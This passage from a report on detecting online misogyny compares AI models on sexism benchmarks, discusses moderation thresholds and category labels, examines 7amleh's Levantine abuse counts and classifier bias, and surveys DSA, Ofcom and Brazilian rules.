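| GPT-4o, text and frames | 79.5 / 78.1 | 65.3 / 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 85.0 / 80.8 | 51.6 / 52.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text and frames | 85.8 / 83.6 | 67.5 / 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text | 72.5 / 72.4 | 50.9 / 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text and frames | 71.0 / 71.3 | 58.7 / 64.6 |
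| Gemini 2.0 Flash, video | 68.3 / 72.7 | 47.2 / 54.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on both tasks than smaller versions of Llama and Qwen, the Spanish model Salamandra 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Adding frames to the transcript raised Claude's accuracy in judging whether a video was sexist by one to three points, but it raised Claude's score on identifying the type of sexism by 16 to 21. The transcript was usually enough to show that a video was sexist, and the frames helped show what type of sexism it contained. Part of the gain on types could have come from detecting more of the sexist videos, but frames still raised that score by 13 to 16 points when only the videos Claude had flagged are counted.

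On a scale where random answers score 0% and perfect answers score 100%, Claude with frames scored 67% to 72% at detecting misogyny and 52% to 58% at sorting it by type.

Claude's main weakness was videos that showed one type of sexism in words and another in pictures. In one YouTube video, the speaker advises men to master a "cold and calculating gaze" while the footage sexualises women's bodies. Claude recognised the stereotype about men but missed the objectification. Across the TikTok and BitChute videos, the correlation between its labels and the annotators' was 0.70 for stereotypes but only 0.15 for objectification.

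The data may partly explain that low figure. Objectification was rare in the dataset, and in those videos the members of one of the two annotation teams agreed on it no more than chance would predict. On YouTube, where agreement was better within both teams, the correlation was higher, at 0.47.

Three annotators rated explanations of 100 videos without knowing whether Claude or a person had written them. Only one scored the human explanations significantly higher, and only for relevance. The ratings measured only how well an explanation fitted the video.

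### EXIST memes and TikTok videos

EXIST added memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025, both in English and Spanish, and sorts them into the same five categories as tweets. It labels a video that criticises sexism as sexist, with "judgemental" as the intention, while FineMuSe labels such a video counter-speech. Researchers therefore can't pool the two datasets' yes-or-no labels for sexism.

The table shows the best 2025 scores that Plaza and colleagues report for single answers, measured by normalised ICM, the similarity score on which 1 is perfect.

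| | Tweets | Memes | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not, best | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Sexist or not, always the most common answer | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Categories, best | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Categories, always the most common answer | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The best video detector closed 44% of the gap between the simple baseline and a perfect score, while the best video categoriser closed only 23%. Plaza and colleagues attribute the lower scores on memes and videos to hard-to-read text, background clutter, irony and references that only some viewers understand.

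Other reasons are possible. Only 18 entries competed on meme detection, compared with 158 on tweets, so a very good one was less likely. The meme labels are also less reliable than MAMI's. Arcos and colleagues report a kappa of 0.28 for whether a meme was sexist and 0.10 for the category "misogyny and non-sexual violence". Each training meme had six annotators, who split three to three on about 15% of the memes.

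The CogniCIC team came first on both meme tasks by prompting Claude 3.7, which could use the picture and text together. On video detection, CogniCIC scored 0.598, just behind another team that scored 0.600 with separately trained classifiers for text, sound and pictures. That other team found text the most informative of the three. Although CogniCIC did well at detecting misogyny in videos, it came only 17th at categorising it.

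In 2026, EXIST received 1,306 entries from 122 teams for memes and videos. The best score for predicting annotators' vote shares in video detection rose from 0.559 in 2025 to 0.594 on the 2026 leaderboard.

The scores that Chaviaras and colleagues report show how one 2026 system did on both tasks:

| Normalised ICM, best of three entries | Single answers | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Memes, sexist or not | 0.53 | 0.43 |
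| Memes, categories | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Videos, sexist or not | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Videos, categories | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Its score for sorting videos into categories, measured on single answers, matches the best of 2025, but its meme scores are well below that year's best. Some of its mistakes resemble those made on text. It gave a 0.86 probability of sexism to a meme that called a man a bitch, although the caption addressed him as "sir". It gave only 0.13 to a joke comparing someone's stepmother to a cow.

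Timing is also a problem with videos, because a sexist remark may last two seconds and a sampled frame may come from a different moment. In development, Chaviaras and colleagues found that adding speech transcripts and two more frames lowered their detection score. Removing the transcripts lowered it further, so the extra frames were probably the problem. But these differences were small, and a change that had helped in development, keeping only the 300 most useful features, made the system slightly worse on the official vote-share test.

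### Eye movements, heart rate and brain activity

For the 2026 EXIST sensor data, viewers wore eye-tracking glasses, a smartwatch that measured heart rate, and a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG) from 16 points on the scalp. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each person viewed 100 to 170 items and answered short questions to check that they were paying attention. The sensors were meant to capture reactions that people might not report when choosing a label.

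Arcos and colleagues analysed recordings from 16 people who viewed the 3,984 training memes. Half wore the eye-tracking glasses and half wore the EEG headset. Viewers spent an average of 13.7 seconds on non-sexist memes, 15.8 on directly sexist ones and 17.6 on those criticising sexism. EEG readings also differed between sexist and non-sexist memes, but heart rate did not differ significantly.

Some of these differences may not be reactions to sexism. The researchers did not match the memes for length or visual complexity, so a meme that criticises sexism may take longer to read.

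They then added the recordings to their system that used captions and written descriptions:

| | Without recordings | With recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not, AUC | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| Categories, AUC | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| Categories, macro-F1 | 0.448 | 0.480 |

The recordings seem to have helped somewhat with detection. The evidence that they helped with sorting memes into categories is weaker, because both gains are smaller than the reported variation between test rounds. F1 improved most for "misogyny and non-sexual violence", from 0.259 to 0.327, but only 51 memes had that as their majority label.

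All these tests used the training memes, in five rounds that each held back a fifth of them. The official results that Chaviaras and colleagues report don't show whether sensor data helped, because all their entries included it.

Even if viewers' sensor recordings clearly helped, they would be hard to use in moderation. The system that Arcos and colleagues tested takes these recordings as part of its input, so a platform would need people wearing sensors to look at each new meme, and those people could label the meme themselves. The recordings would be more practical if a system could learn from them in training and then work without them.

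## When a flag is enough and when a category is needed

A platform can use a detector's output to send a post to a moderator, show it to fewer people or remove it. The right threshold depends on whom a mistake would hurt. A missed post leaves the targeted woman exposed to the abuse. A false alarm takes up a little of a moderator's time if the post only joins a queue, but it silences the writer if software removes the post.

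Suppose that acting on a harmless post has a cost of c, leaving a misogynistic post alone has a cost of m, and p is the probability that the post is misogynistic. If acting would prevent all the harm, it is the better choice when:

p > c ÷ (c + m)

Here are the thresholds for some invented costs:

| Action | Cost of acting on a harmless post | Threshold if a miss costs 10 (an insult) | Threshold if a miss costs 100 (a threat) |
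|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a moderator | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Limit its reach | 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Remove automatically | 90 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Nobody can precisely measure the harm from each kind of mistake, and overconfident probabilities would make the thresholds wrong. But the formula still gives a reason to use categories when they change what the platform does. A threat justifies faster action than an insult, for example, while few platforms would treat stereotyping and dominance differently.

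### Queuing posts for review

The probability that a post is misogynistic is enough to build a queue for moderators. Missing a misogynistic post is the worst error, because no moderator will see it unless someone reports it. The threshold should therefore be as low as the number of moderators allows, even though most posts in the queue will be harmless when misogyny is rare. Categories can help moderators see urgent posts first.

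Delay in responding to abuse can do a lot of damage. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, describes an attack on the journalist Ghada Oueiss that drew 25,000 interactions in 24 hours. Oueiss said Twitter's slow response to her reports allowed the abuse to keep spreading.

Users' reports also enter the queue, usually with a category the user had to choose. Mangurkar and Stuart (2026), in *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny*, criticise reporting forms for forcing women's experiences into preset options. A categoriser could suggest an option instead, but a wrong one might send a threat to the back of the queue, so moderators should be able to see and change the suggestion.

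### Removing posts or limiting their reach

Automatic removal also needs only a flag, but false alarms are the main concern here. Those wrongly sanctioned may include women describing abuse or replying to it, so the threshold for removal should be high and users should be able to appeal to a human moderator.

Some large platforms seem to accept many misses in return for few false alarms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms published about their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, and Instagram 0.97 and 0.73. At a precision of 0.96, 40,000 of every million automatic removals would be mistakes. These are the companies' own figures and cover all kinds of content, so they may not hold for misogyny.

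Limiting a post's reach is milder than removing it. *Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that a platform can use a classifier's output to decide how widely to promote a post without first establishing that the post should be removed. The platform could also ask users to reconsider before sharing, or stop paying people who post abuse.

The objection is that writers may not notice that fewer people are seeing their posts, so they can't appeal. A platform may also apply a mild penalty to many more posts, including lawful opinions. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, acknowledges in its consultation document *A safer life online for women and girls* that misogynistic speech is often legal. It adds that large amounts of such speech can normalise harmful beliefs, and that pile-ons can stop women from speaking freely online or even doing their jobs. Free expression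 is therefore at stake whether a platform removes too much or too little. For a lawful post like the map post, not recommending it to strangers is easier to defend than deleting it, provided the platform tells the writer.

### Whether a category explains a decision

Kirk and colleagues argue that unexplained decisions can leave users confused, angry and mistrustful, and that moderators may work less efficiently if they don't understand or trust a system's labels. Both claims are plausible, but the EDOS competition didn't test them. It scored systems on how well they matched annotators' labels. A direct test would give some users a removal notice with a category and others a notice without one, then compare how well they understood the decision and how often appeals corrected mistakes.

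The name of a category may not explain much anyway. The writer of the map post would learn only slightly more from "stereotyping" than from "sexism". A more useful notice would read, "We limited this post because it says women can't read maps. Our rules don't allow claims that women are less capable than men." The writer could then dispute either the interpretation of the post or the rule itself.

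A wrong category can be worse than none. Suppose a platform correctly decides that the map post breaks its rules but tells the writer it was a threat. The writer can truthfully reply that they threatened nobody, and a moderator who checks only that point may restore the post. The writer may also lose their account for posting a stereotype if the platform punishes threats more severely.

Notices that cite a specific category would often give the wrong reason. If a categoriser chose the right category for 75% of correctly flagged posts, a quarter of the people who wrote them would be given the wrong reason. The EDOS annotators' disagreements over subtypes suggest that people would also struggle to give consistent reasons at the most detailed level. A moderator should therefore confirm any specific category before it appears in a notice. Fully automatic notices should cite only the broad rule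 that the detector was built to apply.

### Counting abuse in the Levant

When researchers use a classifier to count abuse, a mistake on one post matters less, because misses and false alarms partly cancel out. Errors that mostly go in one direction are the most serious, since they can make abuse against a group look rarer than it is. A flag is enough to estimate how much misogyny there is, but researchers need more labels to find out what kind it is or whom it targets.

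*Online Misogyny in the Levant*, published in October 2026 by the Arab digital rights organisation 7amleh, analysed 58,798 abusive posts in Levantine Arabic that appeared on Facebook and X between 1 January and 22 April 2026. It found that 55.2% used language that degrades women, but only 21.3% were directed at a woman. Of the misogynistic posts, 46.3% were aimed at men and insulted them through an absent woman, such as a mother, sister or wife.

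A filter that looked only for slurs could flag many of these insults, but it couldn't tell whether the target was the man or the woman. It would also miss abuse in ordinary words. Accusations of immorality or dishonour were among the most common forms of abuse that 7amleh found, and they can be made without a slur, as in the invented example "Ask her brothers where she was last night."

The average post contained 2.7 forms of abuse, or about 159,000 labels in total. A single-label scheme would have discarded about 100,000 of them.

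The definition of misogyny also greatly affects the count. If 7amleh had left out misogynistic posts aimed at men, the share of posts counted as misogynistic would have fallen from 55.2% to about 30%.

Classifier errors can shift such figures too:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 had produced the 55.2% figure. The true share would be (0.552 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or about 60%. With a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, it would be about 47%. To make this correction, researchers need people to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged posts, because the posts the classifier missed are among the unflagged ones.

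Comparisons between countries are riskier if the classifier works better on some dialects. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that a widely available dataset of Levantine abuse leans towards Lebanese Arabic because its creators searched for Lebanese political figures and events. Suppose 20% of posts in both Lebanon and Jordan are abusive, and a classifier has a false-positive rate of 5% in each. If its recall is 0.90 in Lebanon and 0.60 in Jordan, it will flag 22% of posts in Lebanon and 16% in Jordan, even though the true rates are the same.

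Changing the classifier can create a false trend in the same way. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, tests by the technology organisation Meedan found that the better of two off-the-shelf models detected 54% of relevant Swahili examples, while a model trained on Meedan's data detected 75%. A researcher who switched from that off-the-shelf model to the one trained on Meedan's data would find about 39% more abuse even if the amount online had stayed the same.

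7amleh's percentages describe posts already known to be abusive, so they don't show how common abuse is on either platform. ISD's *Online Hate Speech In Jordan* (2025) reports that 15% of the posts and comments its researchers collected on X over seven months were misogynistic. That figure is a share of everything they collected, so although it is lower than 7amleh's, it doesn't mean Jordan has less misogyny than the wider region.

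### A few categories tied to actions

A platform could use just two categories, sending threats and incitement to urgent review and everything else to the ordinary queue. Systems are better suited to this than to a full category scheme. The best EDOS categorisers rarely confused threats with other kinds of sexism, and nobody would have to decide whether a post counts as stereotyping or dominance.

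However, general detectors miss some threats, so a threat classifier should check every post, not just the ones they flag. Going by the first table, a platform should remove a post with a 50% chance of being a threat, but this would remove many harmless posts. The platform could instead briefly hide such posts until a moderator has read them.

A stronger objection comes from what 7amleh calls the "Severity Paradox". In its data, 53.6% of non-gendered abuse reached the highest severity level, compared with 18% of abuse that degrades women. 7amleh argues that scales based on closeness to physical violence may underrate sexual degradation, damage to a woman's reputation and threats connected with honour. The percentages alone don't prove this, because the non-gendered posts may have contained more death threats. But accusing a woman of immorality can endanger her if her relatives might punish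 her for it. A platform operating in the Levant would have good reason to add such accusations to its urgent category.

Sorting posts by severity also overlooks abuse that builds up over many posts. 7amleh identified 998 people, including 137 women, who had each received abuse from at least five accounts over 30 days or more. Each post might be mild enough to stay up. To find these cases, a platform needs to identify whom each flagged post targets and count the flags per person, which doesn't require sorting posts by type of behaviour.

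### What the rules require

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions. The platform must identify the law or term of service involved, explain why the content breaks it, and disclose any use of automated means in the decision. A platform can meet the requirement to give reasons with a clear rule and explanation, without a label such as dominance or derailing.

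Platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists 16 broad categories, including "cyber violence against women", and the platform must choose one. Platforms can add more specific keywords, such as incitement, harassment or stalking directed at women, but don't have to. The category the EU requires is therefore much broader than those in most misogyny datasets.

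The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* that shared categories make it easy to compare how much cyber violence platforms moderate. Such comparisons call for caution, because Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's summary report listed 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertising, while the database listed only 0.17 million. Even accurate totals would measure moderation more than abuse, since they rise when a platform enforces its rules more strictly.

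The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks related to gender-based violence. Tech Policy Press' *How pornographic platforms address gender-based violence* notes that the DSA doesn't define the term, and Mangurkar and Stuart argue that compliance is hard to judge without shared definitions. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge's *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, the only enforcement on this risk had been proceedings over sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok.

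Criminal law makes finer distinctions between types of online abuse. By 14 June 2027, EU countries must write into national law a directive covering four online offences: sharing intimate or manipulated material without consent, cyberstalking, cyber harassment, and incitement to violence or hatred. A platform might reasonably base its few categories on these offences, since they affect its legal duties. But stalking and harassment often depend on repeated conduct, which a classifier that reads one post at a time can't establish.

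In November 2025, the UK regulator Ofcom published guidance on nine areas where companies can do more to protect women and girls, beyond their legal duties to deal with illegal content and content harmful to children (Ofcom, 2025). According to SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025), the guidance is voluntary, so it can't oblige a platform to categorise misogyny. The Independent reports that the online safety organisation Internet Matters wants the government to make the guidance mandatory.

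Brazil has gone further on coordinated abuse. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, a decree in force since July 2026 requires platforms to look for signs of coordinated harassment and take proportionate steps to limit its reach, even if the victim hasn't complained. Detecting this kind of harassment depends more on linking posts to the same target than on classifying the behaviour in each one.
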